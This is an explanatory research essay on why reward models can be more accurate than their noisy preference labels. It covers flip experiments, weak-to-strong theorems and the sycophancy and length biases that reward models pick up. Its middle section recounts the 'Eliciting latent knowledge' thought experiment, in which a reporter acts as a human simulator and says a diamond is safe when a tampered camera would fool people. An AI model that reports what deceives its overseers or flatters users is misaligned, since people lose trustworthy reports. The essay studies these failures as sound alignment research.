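Another approach is to test the reward model on pairs where the better response can be established without asking anyone for a preference. Stiennon and colleagues did this on a small scale by swapping the roles of the people in a summary, so that the altered version was known to be wrong. Their larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. In another such test, the same model preferred a post's title to the title written twice only 58% of the time.

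RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, collected pairs of this kind along with ordinary preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists the benchmark's sources, which include correct and buggy versions of the same code, requests that a model should or should not refuse, and preference pairs that people had verified by hand. Any wrong labels should be concentrated among the items that the best models miss. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) checked 50 of the items that its ten best models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in language processing judged each item, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark's labels 98% of the time, so the models were wrong on nearly all of these items. When so few labels are wrong, measured accuracy is almost the same as true accuracy.

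*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, uses different labeling methods for different kinds of prompts, and not all of them rely on checkable answers. It uses programs to check 160 prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format, and majority voting for 183 math prompts. Several language models acting as judges label 475 factual prompts, while the labels for 450 safety prompts depend on written criteria and human annotation. Another 102 prompts, in a category called Ties, were checked by hand.

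Only the programs remove judgment from the labeling. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) counts safety and subtle factual questions among the tasks that are hard to verify, and 925 of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* come from those two categories. Careful procedures reduce random errors there, but they protect less against errors that the labelers share with the reward models under test, because the language models that judge factual answers may miss the same errors as those reward models.

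The survey also describes RM-Bench, which breaks down a reward model's accuracy by difficulty. This helps when pairs vary in difficulty, because an improvement on only the hard pairs would be visible in the breakdown but could be missed in an overall average.

All of these tests leave out much of what reward models are for. About 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or question answering. No program can check which of two short stories is better. A high benchmark score also may not predict success in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models after RLHF. RewardBench's successor seems to be a better predictor. Kaufmann and colleagues chose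 it partly because its scores correlate strongly with later performance.

For code or factual questions, a test can in principle show that a reward model is more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. For tone and taste, there may be no standard other than what people prefer, and a reward model can at most predict those preferences better than one person's label does.

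## Why can a model be more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

To be more accurate than its training labels, a model must match most of the correct ones without copying all of the errors. How easily this happens depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random errors cancel out

An error is random if nothing in the prompt or the responses predicts it, such as when a labeler clicks the wrong button. It is systematic if it follows a pattern in the input, such as when a labeler always picks the longer response. A model can learn a systematic error and repeat it on new pairs. It can also memorize a random error on a training pair, but there is no pattern in that error for the model to apply to new pairs.

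Let $p$ be the probability that an error-free label prefers response $a$ to response $b$. If each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the input, the recorded label prefers $a$ with probability

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

When $e$ is below one half, this quantity rises with $p$ and equals one half when $p$ is one half. Flips therefore move probabilities toward one half but never past it. A model that learns the probabilities of the noisy labels and picks the response more likely to be labeled as preferred makes the same choice as a model that learned from clean labels.

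Suppose the flip rate is $e = 0.3$ and one response in each pair is clearly better. The recorded label is then correct 70% of the time. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model learns to give the better response a probability of 0.7, so it ranks every pair correctly even though 30% of its labels were wrong. The flips still shrink the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points, compared with 2.2 points at a flip rate of 10%.

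Flips also damage the ranking when data is limited. Among $n$ labels for the same kind of pair with flip rate $e$, the share that favors the better response is on average $(1-2e)/2$ above one half, while chance moves that share by up to about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio therefore requires $n$ to grow roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Compared with labels that have no flips, this means roughly 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%, while at 50% no amount of data helps.

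A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the version for DPO. If $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ is the ordinary loss when the label prefers $a$ to $b$, the corrected loss for a recorded preference of $y^+$ over $y^-$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2e}.$$

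The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on clean labels, so it restores the gaps. But dividing by $1-2e$ also increases the random variation, so the correction doesn't remove the need for more data.

Averaging reduces the effect of label errors even if nobody labels the same pair twice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes a set of responses in which a noisy judge compares each pair once. Each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the highest-scoring response becomes, on average, almost as good as the best one in the set, because the judge's errors about each response cancel across its many opponents.

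The same analysis also limits how much extra comparisons can help. In an idealized setting where a comparison carries no information about responses other than those compared, the reward that a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons grows at most like $\sqrt{\log M}$, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 40%. Noise doesn't change this limit, but it lowers the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee.

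None of this requires pretraining. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained small networks, with four layers of 64 units, on synthetic comparisons and tested them on clean data. Noisier labels made the learned rewards worse and the results more variable, as expected with a fixed amount of data. Pretraining probably helps in practice, because a model that already represents similar pairs similarly needs fewer labels to average over. But a gain from averaging isn't evidence that the pretrained model had a concept of the better response.

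This works even if errors are more common on some kinds of pairs than others, as long as labelers choose the better response more than half the time on every kind. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) studies a case where label flips become more likely as an example gets closer to the boundary between preferred and rejected. The correct labels are then concentrated on the clearer examples, and the paper's argument for uniform flips still applies.

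A model can learn the labelers' errors if they are usually wrong on some recognizable kind of pair. Consider two sets of labels that are both 70% accurate. In the first, every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a model with enough data can reach 100% accuracy. In the second, the labels are always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the other 30%, which share some visible feature. A model that learns these labels perfectly is only 70% accurate. Label accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model trained on the labels can be.

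### Experiments that flip preference labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped a random share of the labels in 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's public preference dataset, which Tao and Li also used, and trained reward models on the result. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A model with 86 million parameters stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only when half were swapped.

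With 30% of the training labels swapped, this model matched the original human choice on just over 61% of pairs, while the labels matched it on 70%. But this comparison favors the labels, because the unswapped ones are copies of the original choices, including any mistakes.

By a rough estimate of true accuracy, however, the model was about 12 points more accurate than the labels it trained on, though still slightly less accurate than the original human labels. According to Wu, the dataset's researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of pairs. The estimate assumes that both err independently at the same rate, which would then be about 25%. Swapping 30% of such labels leaves $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of them correct. The noisy-test formula from the previous section converts the model's measured accuracy of 61% to a true accuracy of $(0.61 - 0.25)/0.5 = 72\%$. Part of the 12-point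 difference might not be real if the model learned biases that the original labelers shared.

Wu emphasizes the drop in the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. For the small model, the gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and for a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%. Accuracy held steady as the gap shrank, which Wu takes as a sign that accuracy doesn't reflect the damage. The flip formula predicts both the shrinking gap and the steady accuracy. If 25% of the original labels were already wrong, the formula predicts that the gap halves when about 23% of labels are swapped, which falls between Wu's two measurements.

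Smaller gaps alone would do no harm if a developer only used the reward model to pick the best of several responses. Wu tested this by having each reward model choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. More swapping led to worse choices, so the rankings must have gotten worse too. With 30% of labels swapped, the small model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the one trained on unswapped labels. Most of those changes canceled out in the accuracy figure because some made the model agree with a test label and others made it disagree.

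Swapping labels also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even when half the labels were swapped, so that they contained no information, longer responses still tended to score higher. Random errors in the labels can thus lead to systematic errors in the model, because the model's default tendencies have more influence on its scores when the training signal is weak.

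A table in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on response length. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with DPO on the same Anthropic dataset. The change in the probability the model gives a response serves as an implicit reward, and the table reports how accurately this reward ranks pairs.

| Share of labels flipped | Accuracy with random flips | Accuracy with length-dependent flips |
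|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than a point, while length-dependent flips of 10% lowered it by almost 12 points. The figures are somewhat noisy, since accuracy was higher with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%, but that difference is far smaller than the gap between random and length-dependent flips. Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, kept 58.8% accuracy with 40% random flips but fell to 44.9% with length-dependent ones. That is worse than guessing, so the model had presumably learned the pattern in the errors.

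Wu also tried systematic errors, swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping labels on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clear pairs left it largely intact. This is puzzling because the opposite seems more likely for a linear head, since wrong labels on very different responses should pull the weights furthest in the wrong direction. The result also seems to conflict with Tao and Li's finding about close pairs, although they didn't measure the accuracy of a reward model. Until someone explains the difference, Wu's result is weak evidence about which errors matter most.

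### Errors the head cannot express

Averaging can't fully explain the weak-to-strong results, because a weak supervisor's errors aren't random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that the weak label is a fixed function of the input. If the supervisor mislabels a pair once, it will mislabel that pair every time. The student can still avoid this kind of mistake if it can't represent the pattern behind it.

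*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) formalizes this idea as a theorem about a strict readout of the strong model's frozen representation. The model predicts a number and training minimizes squared error, which is simpler to analyze than the loss for comparisons.

Let $g$ be the true target, $w$ the weak label and $s$ the student, each a function of the input. Define the distance between two functions as their average squared difference, $d(u,v) = \mathbb{E}[(u-v)^2]$. The student is the function closest to $w$ among all those that a head can compute from the representation. The theorem assumes that this class is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it, as is true of linear heads. It also assumes that the class contains $g$, so some head would give the right answer on every input. Then

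$$d(s,g) \;\le\; d(w,g) - d(s,w).$$

The student's error is at most the weak supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. A larger misfit therefore guarantees a larger improvement over the supervisor.

To prove this, expand the weak error around the student:

$$d(w,g) = d(w,s) + d(s,g) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-g)].$$

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. Move a small fraction $t$ of the way from the student toward the target, to $s_t = s + t(g-s)$. This function is also in the class, because the class is convex and contains both $s$ and $g$. Since $s$ is the closest function in the class to $w$, $s_t$ can't be closer:

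$$d(w,s_t) = d(w,s) - 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(g-s)] + t^2\, d(g,s) \;\ge\; d(w,s).$$

Subtracting $d(w,s)$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(g-s)] \le 0$. This is the same as $\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-g)] \ge 0$, which completes the proof.

A small example shows which errors disappear. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z$ be independent features with mean zero and variance one. The target is $x_1$, and the weak label is

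$$w = 0.8x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.5z.$$

A linear head on the strong representation can read $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $z$. The weak error is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.38$. The best the head can do at fitting the weak label is $s = 0.8x_1 + 0.3x_2$, whose error is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$. The disagreement is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, exactly the difference between the two errors. (For linear heads with no constraint on the weights, the inequality is always an equality.)

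The error in $z$ vanishes because the head can't express it, even though $z$ is as much a fixed part of the supervisor's behavior as $x_2$ is. The error in $x_2$ remains in full. If the features are normally distributed, the weak label ranks 80% of random pairs correctly and the student ranks 89% correctly. The student's head still reads out a mixture of the right concept, $x_1$, and a wrong one, $x_2$.

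A more capable student could do worse here. If its representation also made $z$ readable, the head would fit the weak label perfectly and be no more accurate than the supervisor. A student can outperform its supervisor this way only if a head can read the target, but not all of the supervisor's errors, from the student's representation.

The assumption that the head can express the target is essential. If the target is instead $x_1 + 0.5z$, with the same weak label and student, the weak error is 0.13, the student's error is 0.38, and the disagreement is still 0.25. The student has discarded something true in the weak label, so the disagreement measures a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. An experimenter who doesn't know the target can't tell the two cases apart by the size of the disagreement.

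Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal in simulations. When a 2-layer network supervised an 8-layer network, the gain almost equaled the disagreement. When they swapped the two, the plots became mirror images. The larger network also became the worse student when it had much less data to learn its representation from, so size alone doesn't determine which model should supervise.

On real data, the theorem is more useful for choosing between models than for bounding their error. Charikar and colleagues trained students on the labels of different weak models to predict properties of molecules, then chose the student with the lowest value of the weak model's error minus the student's disagreement with it. This found the best student on two of three datasets and a reasonable one on the third. On one of the two successes, however, the theorem's upper limit on the squared error was −0.89, which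 is impossible because a squared error can't be negative, and the actual error was 1.39. A second theorem adds error terms for finite data and for targets that the head can't express exactly, and these terms were evidently large on such small datasets.

### From squared error to preference labels

Reward models use a logarithmic loss on probabilities, which the original theorem does not cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this case, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, for the disagreement. But the extension requires two changes to the training.

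The theorem requires training to minimize the KL divergence from the student to the weak label. Naive training minimizes the divergence from the weak label to the student, which is a different quantity because KL divergence is not symmetric. The theorem also requires the class of heads to be convex. Linear heads whose output passes through the sigmoid function $\sigma$ don't form a convex class, because averaging the probabilities from two such heads generally doesn't give the output of a third. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ heads, with an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, and use $k = 100$.

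The theorem's guarantee applies to the student's loss, not its accuracy. A student can lower its loss by becoming less confident where it is wrong, without changing which response it ranks first. The theorem also does not guarantee any improvement when the student's heads can express the weak labels exactly, since the student would then copy them.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method on four language datasets, using the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students disagreed with the supervisor more and had lower losses. Under the theorem, the gains should be at least as large as the disagreement, apart from the error term, but they were smaller. This is partly because even students trained on correct labels couldn't express the target. When the researchers replaced the true labels with the best strong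 model's predictions, the gains came closer to the predicted size.

None of the four datasets contains preferences. OpenAI's public code for weak-to-strong experiments includes one preference dataset, Anthropic's. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left it out because earlier results on it were too noisy, and no model seemed to do better than random guessing.

### Correctly labeled neighbors

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can also correct errors that its head could, in principle, reproduce. Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative if it contains "horrible" more often, and leaves it unlabeled if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and then learns nothing else. A linear head on SentenceBERT, a model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists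 of numbers, can't easily treat a review differently because of one word. To repeat the rule's mistake on a negative review that contains "incredible", it would also have to misjudge many similar reviews that the rule labeled correctly.

The theory defines neighbors as inputs that should be treated alike, such as paraphrases of the same text. It requires the student to be consistent, giving most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbors. It also requires expansion with some constant $c$. This means that if a group makes up a share $u$ of the correctly labeled examples in a class, and $u$ is above some minimum, the group's neighbors make up more than a share $cu$ of the mislabeled examples in that class.

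Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and $c = 0.8$. Suppose also that the student is right on 95% of the correctly labeled examples and always gives the neighbors of those it gets right the same answer. These neighbors include at least $0.8 \times 0.95 = 76\%$ of the mislabeled examples, so the student gets those right too. Its total error is therefore at most $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.24$, or about 9%, less than half that of its labels.

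A consistent student will also usually get an unlabeled input right if enough of the input's neighbors have correct labels. This could help a reward model score new responses during reinforcement learning, but only while those responses still have neighbors in the training data.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. To estimate expansion, they generated paraphrases that removed the telltale word or replaced it with the correct one. For negative reviews, they measured $c \approx 0.85$. The rule was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews it labeled, and the student on only 4%. For positive reviews $c$ was about 0.50, and the student did not improve on the rule, with errors of 35% and 33%. Their error bound correctly separated the two cases. On reviews that the rule left unlabeled, the student was wrong on 16% of negative and 29% of positive ones, much better than guessing.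 (The student figures are the worst of five training runs.)

This is a good test because the theory predicted a failure as well as a success, but it is very small, with a single dataset and a two-word rule. The method for measuring expansion searches only some of the relevant groups of examples, so it may overestimate $c$.

For preference data, a natural neighbor of a pair is the same pair with both responses reworded. Expansion is then plausible when a labeler's mistake depends on the wording. If the labeler preferred a response because of one flattering phrase, many rewordings will lack the phrase and have the correct label, and a consistent reward model can learn from those. Expansion is much less plausible when the labeler would make the same mistake after rewording. A labeler who misses an error in a proof will miss it in most paraphrases, so the mislabeled pair has mostly mislabeled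 neighbors, and consistency reinforces the mistake.

### What finetuned reward models change

The misfit theorems assume a fixed representation, but finetuning can make new features readable. In the worked example, the network could learn to make $z$ readable, and the head would then copy that error too. This may be why the accuracy of Burns and colleagues' larger students often rose and then fell during training. The theorems also assume a convex set of functions, which the functions a whole network can compute generally don't form. Charikar and colleagues still found that gain tracked disagreement in simulations with three simple non-convex classes, but those classes only added a nonlinear function after a linear head.

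The theorems also assume that training finds the best fit to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues' students may have been well short of that fit after a single pass through the data, and the theorems don't account for any accuracy a student gains because it hasn't yet learned some of the labels' errors. The theorems don't cover the ordinary loss on probabilities that naive training uses, either.

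Also, probably no head can read out the right answer on every pair. Errors in the test labels probably explain only some of the ceiling models' mistakes on the ChatGPT comparisons. Where a model can't express the true preference, disagreeing with the weak labels may lower its accuracy, as in the mirror-image example.

Lang and colleagues' theory does not require a fixed representation, so it is easier to apply to finetuned models. It does require the model's predictions to be consistent across neighboring inputs, and the Bradley-Terry loss has no term that rewards this consistency. Pretraining may provide it, but there is less reason to expect it to last the more closely finetuning fits individual labels.

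The averaging argument carries over best to finetuning because it makes no assumption about the representation. It requires that errors be independent of the input, or at least that labelers be right more often than not on every kind of pair. Human labelers violate this condition when they share a bias, and a weak supervisor violates it on every pair it gets wrong. Burns and colleagues tested how much such violations matter by training student models on artificial labels with different kinds of errors.

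## What happens when the labelers' errors follow a pattern?

If labelers reliably favor flattering responses, a reward model can predict their labels better by learning to favor those responses too, but this makes it less accurate at judging flattering responses. In the extreme case, the model learns to predict which response a labeler would choose, mistakes included, even if its pretrained network represents which response is better.

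### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this outcome with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among complicated sequences of actions. A model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show for each sequence, and the system picks sequences whose forecast video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow.

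The developers therefore add a second output head, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and the developers train it on people's answers about simple cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into terms people understand, so it reports that the diamond is gone when the predictor represents it as gone. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into believing it is.

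The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on cases that people judge correctly, so they have the same loss there and the labels can't determine which one training produces. Any systematic mistake in the labels favors the human simulator, because only the human simulator copies the mistake.

A reward model's scoring head resembles the reporter, since it also takes a pretrained network's activations as input and is trained on human judgments. A scoring head that worked like a direct translator would give the better response a higher score, while one that worked like a human simulator would give a higher score to whichever response a labeler would pick.

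EleutherAI's Bayesian account, in which the student's prior favors the true task and the labels favor the supervisor's habits, allows a rough estimate of how much mistakes matter. Suppose a learner compares two explanations of $n$ labels. One is that the labels follow the truth, with random errors at rate $e$. The other is a rule that predicts every label, errors included. The evidence then favors the rule by $n\,H(e)$ bits, where

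$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

If one of 10,000 labels is wrong, the evidence favors the labelers' rule over the truth by about 15 bits, or odds of 27,000 to 1. If 25% are wrong, it favors the rule by more than 8,000 bits. The learner will keep favoring the truth only if its prior outweighs this evidence, but the prior is fixed and the evidence grows with every label. Finetuning isn't exact Bayesian inference, but the calculation fits the way large students' accuracy rose and then fell during training.

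A reward model can fit its training labels better by learning a simple rule that predicts some of the labelers' mistakes, such as "labelers like long answers." It can do this even if a complete simulation of human judgment is too complicated to learn from preference labels.

Christiano and colleagues consider errors in the data a less fundamental problem than the fact that both reporters fit perfect data equally well. They suggest letting people abstain when they are unsure, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes in their judgments, and looking for the few labels that push the model most strongly toward human simulation, so that someone can check or discard them. These remedies suit rare mistakes, but they would help less with a taste that slightly biases thousands of labels, because there may be no small set of outliers to remove.

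### Equal error rates, unequal gains

Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters how easily a student can reproduce its supervisor's errors. In their simplest experiment, they ran a medium-sized model on each question in SciQ, a science dataset, and kept its activations, a list of $d$ numbers. The weak supervisors were linear classifiers trained on only the first $k$ numbers. The student was a linear classifier trained on all $d$, so it could reproduce any of the supervisors exactly by giving zero weight to the numbers that the supervisor didn't use.

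Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled another 13,000 for its student. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors. We would expect this from the misfit inequality, since a student that barely disagrees with its supervisor has little room to improve on it.

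Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, and flipped enough of these at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. The student and its activations hadn't changed, but this time the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from the supervisor that saw 300 numbers. The student was roughly as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips. For example, if the supervisor was right on 75% of questions and the flips reduced that to 65%, a student that gets 75% right is ten percentage points more accurate than its labels, but it may not have corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes.

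In a second set of experiments, on several language datasets, Burns and colleagues finetuned students on labels whose errors followed different patterns. They started from the correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak model got wrong. In different versions, they flipped:

- random examples
- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
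- the examples that the ceiling model got right most confidently

They also trained students on the real weak model's labels. All six sets of labels were equally accurate, but the researchers report that generalization "can vary wildly" between them.

The type of error also affected how training progressed. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect and one rule covers every error. With random errors, students often improved throughout training.

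None of these experiments used preference data, but their results agree with the DPO experiment in the previous section, where length-dependent flips did far more damage than random ones.

### Writing the answer into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which the student could match its weak supervisor's labels just by reading them. They added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in wording such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?"

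With naive training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for keeping its own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108, although the confidence loss still gave a real gain on several tasks.

The students started from the same pretrained models as in the original experiment, so they had the same prior knowledge of the tasks. The only change was that the labels became easy to copy, and this eliminated nearly all of the gain. A student with a latent concept of the task will therefore exceed the accuracy of its labels only if using that concept is easier to learn than any other way of predicting the labels.

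The experiment doesn't show how a student would behave if it had to work out its supervisor's answer itself. Real labelers don't write their judgments into the prompt, so a student would need some knowledge of how they judge to predict their answers.

### Do students copy their supervisors?

Burns and colleagues measured how much a student copies its supervisor by how often the two give the same answer on test examples. With naive training on the language tasks, chess and the ChatGPT comparisons, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 60% of pairs and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's error on at least 20% of all pairs.

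When there are only two possible answers, we can calculate exactly how many errors they share. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy and $g$ their agreement. A student is right when it agrees with a correct supervisor or disagrees with a mistaken one. If it repeats a share $c$ of the supervisor's errors, then $g - s = (2c-1)(1-w)$, so

$$c = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g-s}{2(1-w)}.$$

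Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 61%, and they agree on 80% of pairs. The student then repeats 74% of the supervisor's errors. It corrects the supervisor on 10.5% of all pairs but makes new errors on another 9.5%. A student can therefore correct many of its supervisor's errors and still be only one point more accurate, because it makes almost as many new ones.

In a few cases where the confidence loss worked best, students matched the gold labels more often than the supervisors' labels they had trained on. By the formula, those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' errors on the two-answer tasks.

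Two models can independently fail on the same difficult example, so a shared error isn't always a copied one. It would be useful to measure how often the strong ceiling model, which never saw the weak labels, makes the same errors as the supervisor. Preference data can also have mistakes in the gold labels. If the supervisor and the student both correctly disagree with a human label, this counts as a repeated error.

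Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate and the training objective rewards imitation. On the language tasks, agreement fell most on examples the supervisor got wrong. Agreement also fell with student size on chess and on the ChatGPT comparisons. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. Earlier researchers had noticed something similar in distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

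But on the ChatGPT comparisons, the larger students were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. If they corrected more of their supervisors' errors, they must also have made about as many new mistakes where the supervisor was right. Copying the supervisor less improves accuracy only when the student's judgment is better than the supervisor's.

The decline may also not carry over to human labelers. Little in a language model's training teaches it how a much smaller model goes wrong, but its pretraining data contains an enormous amount of writing by people. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than the student models in their experiments copied the errors of small models.

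Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor already needs a model of how people behave, and a reporter could reuse that model instead of learning its own. They think this reuse is "almost inevitable" if the predictor and reporter are trained together. A pretrained language model is largely a predictor of human writing, so its activations might already contain much of what a scoring head needs to simulate a labeler.

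### Tastes that reward models pick up

In the experiments above, the labels came from small models or contained artificial errors, but ordinary reward models learn from people. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how a preference that labelers share carries over into the reward model's scores. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, and argue that if labelers favor responses that agree with the user, the learned reward will too.

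Suppose labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model from the introduction, but score each response by its quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ if it agrees with the user. They then prefer an agreeing response to one that corrects the user with probability $\sigma(q_{\text{agree}} + b - q_{\text{correct}})$. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly learns the score $q + b$ for agreeing responses and $q$ for the others, up to a constant. More labels only make its estimate of the bonus more precise.

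This reward model can still be more accurate than its labels. Suppose the bonus is 1 point, and the correction is better by 2 points on 80% of pairs and by 0.6 points on the other 20%. Labelers choose the correction 73% of the time on the first group and 40% of the time on the second, so 66.5% of the labels are right. The reward model ranks the correction first on every pair in the first group and on none in the second, so it is right on 80% of pairs. The accuracy claim therefore holds for this model, but the concept claim fails because the model has learned the labelers' bias exactly.

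There is some evidence that people have such tastes. Sharma and colleagues (2023, cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026) analyzed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. They also found sycophancy in several commercial AI assistants, but developers had trained those assistants in many other ways too, so the link between the two findings is only suggestive.

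*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects results on length from several studies. In one, a language model following a principle of preferring longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. Guessing would give about 50%, so the tilt toward longer answers is small, but the principle applied to more than 96% of the pairs.

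A longer answer is often more complete, so some of this preference for longer answers is probably justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to weaken the link between length and reward. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. To measure how much of the preference is a mistake, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in length and little else.

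Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Each pair consists of these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same large preference collection.

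Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists.

The researchers also checked 2,500 training examples to see where these preferences might have come from. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the label favored it 54.4% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of each feature, since a response with technical terms may also be more expert.

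A slight bias in the labels can produce a one-sided preference in the model. Under Bradley-Terry, a 54.4% preference for responses with jargon corresponds to a score difference of only 0.18 points. But if two responses are otherwise equal, that difference is enough that the model always scores the one with jargon higher. The share of pairs on which a model prefers jargon therefore exaggerates the strength of its preference. This could explain part of what Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as models amplifying patterns in their training data.

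But it can't explain why people and models preferred opposite things. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward model's choice, averaged over the five features. A good human simulator would have predicted that people dislike needless jargon. These models had apparently learned a cruder cue that went along with preferred responses in the training data but stopped being useful once the researchers separated it from everything else. Some of the models' preference for these features may not come from the labels, since Wu's reward models favored longer responses even when the labels carried no information.

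The evidence on flattery is weaker. The reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, and people chose it only about half the time. Language models tested as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs per feature, a human percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between people and models could easily be due to chance.

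Bharadwaj and colleagues then finetuned the reward models on additional pairs in which the rejected response displayed one of the features. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Conflicts fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, where the models hadn't been more biased than people before finetuning. The method also requires developers to know which bias they are looking for.

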